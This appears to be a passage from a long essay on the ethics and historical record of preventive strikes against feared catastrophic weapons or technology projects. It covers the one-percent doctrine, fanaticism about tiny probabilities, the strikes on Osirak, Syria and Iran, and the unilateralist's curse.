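A could reply that its strike wouldn't simply move risk from its own citizens to B's, because if the project might kill everyone, B's citizens would benefit from the strike too. That is a fair point about the total risk, but the people A bombed would still bear a much larger share of the harm than anyone in A.

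### The one per cent doctrine and the precautionary principle

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani scientists had met al-Qaida. London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios* adds that, according to a Libyan informant, an Islamist group co-founded by one of the scientists had already offered to help Libya with nuclear weapons. The journalist Ron Suskind described Vice President Dick Cheney's reaction in a 2006 book, and read the passage aloud in PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our ...". He added that it was not about analysis or the weight of the evidence.

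Suskind thinks Cheney's remark guided American policy for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) reports his claim that Cheney applied the same reasoning to Saddam Hussein. *Doctrinal Errors*, in The American Prospect, criticises the doctrine for separating analysis from action and making mere suspicion the standard for acting. Paulos (2006), in *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine*, quotes Suskind's verdict that the bar for evidence was so low that "the word itself almost didn't apply". The Soufan Center, a security research group, objects that the doctrine wastes effort, because officials who prepare for the worst case have less time to work out which cases are likely.

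Cheney could be read sympathetically as saying only that a 1% chance of nuclear terrorism is bad enough to act on. The expected-harm test might well support that, depending on the action. Taken literally, though, the doctrine treats a 1% chance as a certainty. B's 1% chance of killing 10 million people would count as 10 million expected deaths, not 100,000. A would also have to count its 1% chance of starting a war as 500 million deaths. The doctrine would then both require the strike and forbid it, unless officials applied it only to the enemy's dangers and ignored the dangers of striking.

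The precautionary principle has a similar problem. Its mild form, familiar from environmental policy, is that governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger, but this leaves open what they should do. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something dangerous, so B must stop work until it can show that its machine is safe. But bombing is dangerous too, so A must also hold its fire until it can show that the strike is safe. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used the principle to argue against waiting, warning of "the risk of inaction". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that strong versions of the principle are paralysing because they forbid every option, including doing nothing.

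One could keep part of the principle by giving extra weight to irreversible harms. Human extinction is the clearest example, since nobody would survive to rebuild. This favours caution about B's machine, but it also favours responses that A can undo if it has made a mistake, such as sanctions, over bombing, which kills people.

### Fanaticism about tiny probabilities

Extinction would kill eight billion people and also prevent the birth of everyone who might have lived later, which could be a larger number. If A guesses that a quadrillion people (a million billion) would have lived later and counts each of them fully, then cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a billion is worth a million expected lives. A could then justify destroying a city to reduce the risk by an amount too small for anyone to detect.

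Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently huge benefit is better than a guaranteed large benefit. The word doesn't imply extremism here. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom illustrated how someone who holds this view could be exploited. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with a fantastic reward. However little you believe him, he can promise a reward large enough to make up for your doubt. An informant could exploit A's intelligence service in the same way, by describing worse and worse catastrophes until A sent its bombers.

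It is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that seems wrong. Suppose A can certainly save a million people. A 99% chance of saving a hundred million looks better, and so does each further trade that lowers the chance by a hundredth of itself and multiplies the number saved by a hundred. After two thousand such trades, the chance of saving anyone is about one in 500 million. Anyone who still prefers to save the original million for certain must refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better. Hayden Wilkinson uses reasoning of this kind in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas are more even-handed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), where they show that every theory of value under uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, timid about tiny increases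 in risk, or inconsistent in how it ranks the options.

This is an unsolved problem, but A can decide about B without solving it. The strike also has a tiny chance of causing extinction, perhaps through a war that escalates or a rival who rushes to build something worse. A fanatic has to compare that chance with the chance that the strike prevents extinction. If A has no real evidence about which is larger, even fanaticism gives it no good reason to bomb. The weakness of this reply is that a little evidence would be enough to change the conclusion. Someone with a plausible theory of why B's machine is slightly more dangerous than the war could still claim that the expected value overwhelmingly favoured striking.

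### Three ways to limit the calculation

A rule could set a minimum probability below which A may not strike, however many lives are at risk. Luban's 80% would rule out the strike in all four rows of the table. With such a minimum, a frightened adviser could not justify a strike just by raising the estimated death toll. A could still respond to smaller risks in other ways. For example, any sensible regulator would refuse to license a machine with a 1% chance of killing everyone, but that does not mean a 1% chance is enough to justify killing people.

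Whether a threat meets such a minimum depends on how A divides up the danger. If a hundred independent projects each carry a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%, though no single project comes near 80%. Luban faced the same problem with risks that build up over years. His answer, that A must look at the facts behind the number, works well for hostile states because governments have intentions and records, but a machine has no intentions and, if it is the first of its kind, no record.

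A could instead require better evidence for more drastic action. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, thinks that preventive war is rarely justified, and that whether it is depends on what the attacker can know. An engineer who has tested thousands of valves may say that one valve has a 1% chance of failing. An official who knows nothing about B's machine may also say 1%, mainly because it sounds small. Unlike the expected-harm test, a standard of evidence distinguishes between these two estimates.

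In the earlier example, better evidence can make bombing pass the test. If A bombs all twenty suspected projects when each would threaten 10 million people, it loses 400,000 expected lives to save 50,000. If inspectors find the one real project and A bombs only that, it loses 20,000 to save the same 50,000. McMahan makes a similar point about intentions. He says the moral and legal position of preventive defence would be profoundly different if an "intentionometer" could detect them without error.

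Requiring certainty would rule out action against anything unprecedented, because conclusive proof of a single irreversible disaster might arrive only with the disaster itself. But A can often prove part of its case. It may be able to show that the project exists, that B has lied about it and that independent experts share the fear, even if the exact chance of catastrophe remains disputed. A also needs evidence that its strike would help, and supporters of a strike tend to demand less evidence of this.

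The remaining option is to rule out certain acts regardless of the calculation, such as deliberately killing people who are not responsible for the danger. Such a limit protects people even when A is mistaken about B, because it doesn't depend on A's estimates. It also gives A a reason to destroy equipment rather than kill the people who work with it. McMahan defends Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak partly because he believed nobody had died in it.

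Few writers treat such limits as absolute. McMahan would let a great enough disaster override the protection of the innocent. Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism*, recalls that Walzer reluctantly accepted nuclear deterrence, although it depended on a threat to kill millions of civilians. Walzer argued that governments make the threat so that they never have to carry it out, and that it looks tolerable compared with the slaughter itself. An absolute limit can look monstrous if breaking it would save 8 billion people. Yet an exception for that case would apply where A's numbers are least reliable, and where a government that had exaggerated the danger would most want it. This is a good argument for keeping the limit firm, though it will not persuade anyone who is sure of the numbers.

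Even a firm limit on means restrains only what A does, so A could destroy an empty building at night, kill nobody and still start the war that reverses the result in the table.

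## Have strikes on feared weapons projects worked?

In the expected-harm test, we assumed that A's strike would halve the danger from B's project. Nobody can measure that reduction for a real strike, but governments have attacked one another's nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1942, and historians now know a fair amount about what followed. A strike can destroy a facility and still give the government that built it a stronger reason to want the weapon, so the verdict may depend on whether one judges the strike the next day or ten years later.

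### Osirak, 1981

In the mid-1970s France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, for a site near Baghdad. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was to inspect it, but Israeli officials still feared that Iraq would divert the reactor's highly enriched uranium fuel or use the reactor to make plutonium, the other common bomb material.

Israel tried to talk France out of the deal and failed. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Israel also approached Iran in 1977 about a joint attack on Iraq's nuclear sites. Iran was not interested then, but in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded, Iranian aircraft hit the reactor and did only minor damage.

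Israel's leaders disagreed about whether to bomb the reactor. The heads of the Mossad and military intelligence were among those who doubted that the danger was close enough to justify a raid. Prime Minister Menachem Begin expected the reactor to start up within months, after which bombing it could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. He therefore treated start-up as the deadline for a raid, although any Iraqi bomb was still years away.

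On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann, so McMahan was wrong to believe that nobody had died. Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed. His argument held only if Iraq wanted a weapon, the reactor could produce material for one, inspectors would miss the diversion of that material, and Saddam would use the bomb despite Israel's ability to retaliate. The evidence for the first claim was decent, but the other three were much more doubtful.

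The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487 on 19 June. The resolution strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called it a serious threat to the whole system of IAEA inspections. It recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, considered Iraq entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors, but it imposed no sanctions. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, objected that the raid was not a last resort because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. That objection left open whether the United States would have accepted the same raid after another year of failed diplomacy.

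### What the raid did to Iraq's programme

Supporters of the raid credit it with keeping Saddam from getting the bomb. Amos Yadlin, who flew in it and later headed Israeli military intelligence, wrote in 2012 that Iraq never fully resumed its programme. Dick Cheney, as US defence secretary, thanked the Israeli air force commander for making the 1991 Gulf War easier. An essay on History News Network argues more narrowly that the strike gave Israel time but did not stop Saddam from wanting a bomb.

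*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses several new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid on Osirak triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. In her account, as summarised in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Iraq's nuclear work was drifting before the raid, political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", and the reactor was poorly designed for making one. Her International Security policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, explains that Iraq wanted the reactor mainly for practice, because engineers who had learned to run it could later have run a larger one that no inspector visited.

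After the raid, Saddam gave the scientists a clear order and far more support. They switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, which was slower and harder to produce but easier to hide. The programme wasted much effort, but Braut-Hegghammer concludes that by 1991 it was on the threshold of a weapons capability. In arguing against Yadlin, The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* points out that UN inspectors who entered Iraq after the Gulf War were surprised by the programme's size.

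This evidence establishes what Iraq did and when more firmly than why. Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran, which would have given Saddam a reason to want the bomb even if Israel had not attacked. Some of the testimony also comes from Iraqi scientists, who had an interest in describing their earlier work as peaceful. A defender of the raid can accept nearly all of Braut-Hegghammer's history and still argue that the harder route delayed Iraq long enough, since it had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But then the raid's success depended on Saddam starting a war he could not win before his scientists had finished, which nobody in Israel could have planned on in 1981.

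### The wider record of attacks

The American political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tried to look beyond the argument over one reactor. The first of their two studies, published as a journal article in 2010, asked when states attack nuclear programmes or seriously consider doing so. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009), the working version, covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if a leader authorised one that never took place, if a government asked another to join one, or if a leader or cabinet-level official argued for one in private.

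They then tested statistically what made attacks and plans more likely. States were more likely to target a programme if they had already fought its owner, if the owner was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them in the way earlier writers had supposed. Some individual cases seem to contradict this. Fuhrmann, for example, quotes Indian officials who feared condemnation if they bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s. Both can be true, since fear of condemnation may decide a close case without explaining much of the overall pattern. Leaders may also prefer to remember a principled reason for holding back.

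The second study, from 2011, assessed how far each of sixteen attacks between 1942 and 2007 set back the programme it targeted. It included only state-sanctioned attacks meant to delay a bomb. Peacetime strikes caused short delays. Strikes during wars did worse, because the attackers missed their targets or didn't know where to find them. In 1942 British commandos failed to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's reactor research, and an Allied air raid in 1943 held up production for a few months. After the war Allied investigators found that Germany had been far from building a bomb.

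In 1991 American aircraft hit many Iraqi nuclear sites but left others alone because planners had never heard of them.

The strikes that caused the most delay came well before any weapon was close, when the programme was small and its losses were hard to replace. International law gives a state the least freedom to strike at that stage. By the time a danger is imminent enough to satisfy Webster's formula, there may be too many sites to hit and too many people who know how to rebuild them. A strict imminence test may therefore rule out the most effective strikes. This doesn't show that early strikes are justified, because an attacker also knows least about its enemy's intentions at the start.

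The study's encouraging finding about peacetime strikes rests on a very small sample. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two since 1941, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Their count evidently excludes American strikes on Iraqi plants in the 1990s, after the Gulf War. Both Israeli targets were single sites, and both owners relied on foreign suppliers. France refused to help Iraq's programme after the raid, so Israel benefited from the political effect as well as the physical damage. A strike would not bring that political benefit against a state that already makes its own equipment and has no supplier to deter.

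### The Syrian reactor, 2007

In 2007 Israel told the United States that Syria was building a reactor with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence officers were confident about the reactor but had little evidence of a wider weapons programme, such as a plant to extract plutonium. Bush later wrote that destroying the building would have been easy, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or announced justification would have brought "severe blowback".

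Israel destroyed the reactor itself in September, before it began operating. Syria denied that it had been a reactor and bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. Few governments condemned the raid, and Fuhrmann notes that some observers took the others' silence for private approval. Israel said nothing officially until 2018, which probably helped President Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating, since he could pretend that little had happened. Because of its silence, Israel also published no evidence for other governments to check before new concrete covered the site.

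The raid on Syria's reactor is the best case for a preventive strike. The target was a single building, the intelligence about it was right, no war followed, and Syria is not known to have started again. Supporters of the raid also point out, with some reason, that the Islamic State group later overran the surrounding province. The raid can explain why Syria apparently did not rebuild in the first few years. From 2011, the civil war could account for much of the result, because the government would have struggled to rebuild a reactor even with North Korean help.

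### China and other cases of restraint

President John F. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb as much as Begin feared an Iraqi one. In 1963 his officials examined ways to stop it, which Fuhrmann says included sabotage by agents from Taiwan and the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Kennedy's envoy raised the subject in Moscow, but Soviet leaders showed no interest in helping. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would change too little to justify the political and military risks of an attack. That September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than strike it without provocation, and China tested one in October.

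China did not use its new weapon or conquer its neighbours under its protection, and within eight years an American president visited Beijing. A successful strike would have put that reconciliation at risk, and a failed one might have started a war with the world's most populous country. But restraint also contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. China's test strengthened the case in India for building a bomb, and India carried out its own test in 1974. China later gave Pakistan important help with its weapons.

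Other governments that held back saw very different results.

| Programme | Who considered a strike | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| China | United States, 1963–64 | China tested in 1964 and built an arsenal, which it has never used |
| South Africa | Soviet Union, 1970s | South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them itself |
| Pakistan | India, 1982–87 | Pakistan tested in 1998, and a network run by one of its scientists sold enrichment technology abroad |
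| North Korea | United States, 1994 | A deal froze plutonium production for eight years, then collapsed; North Korea tested in 2006 |

None of these decisions has led to nuclear war, but that is weaker reassurance than it sounds. If an arsenal carried a 0.5% chance each year of causing a nuclear war, it would still have about a 73% chance of getting through sixty-two years without one:

(1 − 0.005)^62 ≈ 0.73

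China's record rules out a very high annual risk, of the kind Kennedy seems to have feared, but not a small one. The South African case is harder to fit into any argument for striking early. The Soviet Union correctly identified South Africa's preparations for a nuclear test, and a raid might have looked like an intelligence success, yet South Africa gave up its weapons when its politics changed.

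### Selection and the missing counterfactual

Comparing the programmes that governments bombed with the ones they left alone can mislead, because governments don't choose their targets at random. Israel attacked Iraq and Syria partly because each country's programme depended on one important facility. The United States left China and North Korea alone partly because it expected the consequences of a strike to be too severe.

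Suppose a strike causes a long delay in 80% of programmes that depend on a single building, but in only 20% of programmes spread over many sites. If governments attack only the first kind, the historical success rate will be 80%. A minister who applies that rate to a programme with twenty sites will greatly overestimate the chance of success. This is a selection effect, and collecting more cases will not correct it if governments keep choosing the same sort of target.

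Selection can also make strikes look less effective than they are. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states attack the enemies they fear most. Those enemies may also be the most determined to rebuild. Saddam might have sought a bomb in secret whatever Israel did, while a milder government might have given up after one raid. The two biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

A deeper difficulty remains even if one studies a single case perfectly. A strike's delay is a difference between two dates:

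delay = date of the first bomb after a strike − date of the first bomb without one

To judge whether a strike worked, historians need to compare when the country would get the bomb with a strike and without one, but at most one of these dates can ever be observed. Iraq never built a bomb, so for Osirak they have neither. They have to estimate when Iraq would have finished if there had been no raid, no invasion of Kuwait and no Gulf War, which is why careful scholars with the same documents can disagree. Restraint is hard to judge for the same reason. A government that holds back can't prove that the quiet decade that followed would also have been quiet if it had struck, while one that strikes will naturally take credit for any quiet that follows.

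### Iraq in 2003

Sometimes the evidence eventually settles what the danger was. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts dissented. Inspectors returned to Iraq the following month. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme, and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later.

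The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The project that officials had described to the public did not exist, though the group thought Saddam wanted to keep the option of resuming work once sanctions ended. More than 100,000 civilians died violently in the war and the years of fighting that followed.

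Inspectors were in Iraq gathering evidence that could have exposed the false alarm, but the governments that most feared the weapons did not wait for it. They had some excuse, because intelligence agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991. Analysts were anxious not to be fooled again, which made them more likely to overestimate the programmes this time.

The inspectors had also done most of the earlier work. After the Gulf War they entered Iraq under Council resolutions, found plants that the bombing had missed, and supervised their destruction. In 1993 the United States fired missiles at one enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors. That strike is among the closest cases in this record to authorised enforcement, because Iraq had broken a rule the Council had published, although the Council did not vote on the strike itself. If any use of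 force worked in Iraq, it was the kind that got inspectors into the country and kept them there. But getting them in took a full-scale war and a defeated government, and no one would choose to fight such a war for that purpose.

### What the strikes on Iran destroyed and hid

Iran behaved as if it had studied these cases. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that bombing its programme would achieve much, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and had the experts to rebuild. They also thought an attack fairly unlikely because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly, but the two countries had done so by June 2025.

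President Trump said that the June 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites, but the Pentagon estimated the following month that they had delayed the nuclear programme by only one to two years. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, lists seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material and that the agency thinks the attacks affected, as well as an unfinished reactor. Thirteen other facilities were not affected. In the war that began on 28 February 2026, further attacks damaged entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment site, and satellite images showed severe damage to a heavy water plant that Iran said had been attacked.

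On this evidence, Fuhrmann and Kreps were too pessimistic about whether an attacker could reach several well-protected sites, but their worry about what an attacker could not find looks much better founded. The IAEA estimates that just before the first strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, nearly all of which its inspectors had verified. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90%. By the agency's yardstick, Iran's stock would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported early in 2026 that the agency and Western governments believed most of the stock had survived. The agency can no longer say how much there is, where it is or what form it is in.

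Inspectors have also never seen the new enrichment facility at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

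The strikes were one of several reasons inspectors lost access in Iran. In February 2021, Iran had barred them from the workshops that make its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the agency's board found it in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked. But the agency stopped its checks when the bombing started and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. A deal signed in Cairo in September 2025 might have returned inspectors to the damaged sites, but Iran ended it in November after a critical board resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

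Each side blames the other for what has happened since. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that past attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Murphy reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the board's meeting in November that no technical obstacle remained, and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's security worry may be sincere, since an accurate list of surviving material would help its attackers. But Iran is still bound by its agreement with the agency, and the worry also gives it a convenient reason to hide whatever it likes.

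By November inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr power station, which the attacks had left intact. The agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It has not found that Iran is building a bomb, which Iran denies wanting, but it cannot rule that out. Braut-Hegghammer had warned in her 2011 brief that strikes could drive a programme underground and leave outsiders with a false sense of security. She had also suggested that attacking a state which could already make bomb material, but had not decided to build a bomb, might hurry it into doing so. The first warning fits Iran fairly well so far, except that outsiders do not seem to feel secure, and nobody outside Iran's leadership can yet tell whether the second does.

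The diplomatic results have been equally mixed. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that when the Council met in October, Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda. They could not block it because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes.

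When Israel and the United States struck Iran in June 2025, they had the International Atomic Energy Agency's recent measurements of its enriched uranium, but anyone who proposes a new strike on that uranium now would have to guess where it is.

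## Why is it riskier when each actor decides alone?

Several governments may be guessing about the same hidden facility at once. Suppose state A is one of ten states that fear B's project and could bomb it. All ten care only about the common good, and bombing would do more harm than good. Nine realise this, but the tenth overestimates the danger from B and sends its aircraft to attack.

### The unilateralist's curse

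Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone that affects all the others. Each actor estimates the value of the step with some error. Someone takes the step if even one estimate is above zero, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. For a strike, the highest estimate will usually come from whoever is most frightened of B.

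Economists describe a similar problem in auctions, called the winner's curse. If ten companies bid for an oil field and each makes its own estimate of how much oil is there, the winner is probably the one that overestimated the most, and it tends to pay too much. The ten states want to do good rather than make money, but that doesn't protect them from the same mistake.

Let q be the chance that one actor wrongly judges a harmful strike worthwhile, and let n be the number of actors. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them avoid the mistake is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one of them makes it is

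1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 5%, a single actor strikes wrongly 5% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so rises to 40% with ten actors and over 99% with a hundred. Few places are within reach of a hundred air forces, but n rises quickly if private groups can also do serious damage. The risk is this high even though no actor in the example is reckless and each is right 95% of the time, which is probably better than real governments do when they assess secret weapons programmes.

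Extra actors do not cause this harm when a strike is worthwhile, because one or two timid governments cannot stop the others from striking. The unilateralist's curse therefore leads to too many strikes, and the excess does not cancel out over many cases.

Bostrom and colleagues give the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb and confided in other scientists. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner,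 was wrong to release a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, which he did because he thought they could do little harm.

### When the actors share their mistakes

The 40% figure holds only if the states' errors are independent, and governments' errors are often connected. If all ten states rely on the same satellite pictures and the same defector, they will all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a wrongful strike falls to 5%. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a false report misleads all ten, and the rest of each state's 5% comes from independent mistakes. The chance of a wrongful strike is then about 28%.

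Shared errors make acting alone less dangerous, but they also make a vote less useful.

| How ten actors' errors are related | At least one strikes wrongly | At least six vote wrongly for a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | About 3 in a million |
| A 2% chance that everyone is misled, with separate errors besides | 28% | 2% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% |

If governments err independently, six of them would have to make the same unlikely mistake, which almost never happens. But if one false report fools everyone, they will vote for the strike unanimously. So A can't count nine allies who agree with it as nine confirmations until it has checked where they got their information. A reader commenting on the online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagined a guru who supplies 90% of the population with their opinion on some question. A poll would show an overwhelming majority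 even though only one person had thought about the question.

A bias that all the actors share is a different problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier draft of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out that if people generally overrate a step, even a single actor may well take it when it is harmful. If people are generally too cautious, the curse might offset their caution, though the draft suggests that this is rare.

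### Correcting for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough that such action is no longer expected to happen too often. The principle doesn't forbid acting alone, and they describe several ways to follow it.

A could begin by sharing its evidence. If its alarm comes from a misread photograph, another government's analysts might notice. But A may not know who else is considering a strike, and it may have informants to protect. Sharing the evidence could also be dangerous, for example if it showed how to make B's pathogen. Even governments that have seen the same evidence may disagree about what to do.

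A could also correct its own estimate. A sensible bidder works out what the oil field is probably worth if every rival has valued it less, and bids no more than that. In the same way, A can ask what it would think of the strike if it knew that the others had considered it and declined. Suppose A starts out thinking it equally likely that a strike is worthwhile or harmful. Each government has a 60% chance of recognising a worthwhile strike and a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful one for a worthwhile one. Once A's own analysts favour the strike, A should be about 92% confident:

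0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 0.92

If three other governments have independently examined the question and declined, A's confidence should drop to about 47%:

(0.60 × 0.40³) ÷ (0.60 × 0.40³ + 0.05 × 0.95³) ≈ 0.47

An actor can partly correct for this risk without hearing from the others. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the benefit should look before anyone acts. A lone actor should act on any apparent benefit above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations of the actors' errors with two actors and to 1 with four. They doubt that people can usually make this calculation in real situations, where the value of an action is rarely a single number.

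The remaining option is for A to keep its opinion but let a group decide, which "The Unilateralist's Curse" calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person able to act decide, would lift the curse by reducing n to one. Nobody would accept that rule, and the tallest person might have poor judgment, so the paper suggests deferring to existing laws or holding a majority vote. If the actors cannot communicate, each can imagine how a vote would go and act only if it expects a majority in favour. Scientists have managed something similar by consensus. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused their work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

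The result of a vote on bombing B's facility would depend heavily on who could vote. A vote among states able to bomb it would probably lean towards bombing, since states that disapprove of such strikes may never have acquired the means. A vote among everyone affected would include B's own citizens. Bostrom and his co-authors do not settle who should vote, or whether a state that intends to bomb whatever the result should have a vote at all.

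A procedure can also let any one member block action. If bombing B really were the best course, and each of the Security Council's five permanent members had an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise, the chance of at least one mistaken veto would be about 23%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, so under their principle a permanent member should also be slow to use its veto. They accept that some vetoes reflect national interests, and correcting for honest error won't prevent those.

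### Bad groups, short deadlines and reckless builders

Deferring to a group makes little sense if the group is corrupt or has an interest in the outcome. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would do harm, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate might have voted to publish. In their earlier draft, they also worry that deferring to the group would help harmful groups, such as a cartel of mafia bosses, stick together.

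*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that history may not favour its principle, since mavericks have caused much progress. This may be because people remember the successes better, or because the curse did some good when societies were too deferential in other ways. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that pressure to conform is still strong, and that a general rule against acting alone would add to it. Its examples include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false.

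These people deserve their reputations, but their cases give little support to A. Neither Ellsberg nor the other three killed people to prevent a disaster they feared, and Petrov's decision made a strike less likely. The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, but treats altruists acting alone as at most a minor part of the danger there.

A's ministers may object that B will start its machine before anyone can organise a vote. The principle partly allows for such an emergency, because the value of a strike already includes the harm of not striking. A can also correct its own estimate in an afternoon, or imagine a vote in a few minutes. A is in real difficulty only if a full exchange of evidence is the only way to reveal its mistake and there is no time for one. But A's belief that time has run out is also an estimate, and the most frightened of ten governments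 is likely to think the deadline is closer than it is.

A could fairly add that B is acting alone too. If ten laboratories could each start a dangerous machine, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly believing it safe, the formula would again give a 40% chance that at least one starts it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that institutions already control the problem in much of ordinary life. For example, a researcher should pass on a promising malaria drug despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He thinks protection is much weaker when there is a small risk of extreme harm, when a field is badly regulated, and when a technology is new, and that future AI will meet all three conditions. He wants large technology companies to correct for the curse before they launch products that could harm many people.

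Armstrong's argument gives A a good reason to distrust B, particularly if other laboratories looked at the same machine and refused to build it. But it gives A no better reason to trust itself, since A may be bombing because it is the most frightened government, just as B may be building because it is the most confident laboratory. If both keep acting on their own estimates, B can rebuild and A can bomb again. A common procedure for approving launches could catch B's mistake without relying on A's judgement.

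### Self-serving bias

In the basic model, the actors make honest mistakes, which are as likely to count against a strike as for it. Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt this in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), suggesting that people run on "corrupted hardware". Human ancestors may have done well by sincerely believing themselves morally better than corrupt leaders, overthrowing them, and then enjoying power themselves. Their descendants would have inherited both the sincerity and the desire for power. If so, feeling righteous about seizing power is weak evidence that doing so would help anyone else.

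Yudkowsky concludes that people need rules that hold even when breaking them seems to be for the best, such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He argues that a rule against only those acts that merely seem beneficial would be useless, because people would say their own act really was beneficial.

Philosophers like to test such rules with a case in which pushing one person in front of a train is certain to save five others. Yudkowsky thinks it dodges the question to reply that no human could be that certain, since every legal system has to accept some risk of jailing the innocent. He still defends the rule by its consequences, arguing that people who know their judgement is unreliable will generally do better by keeping to it. He would not impose it on a well-designed AI, which he expects to lack this human weakness.

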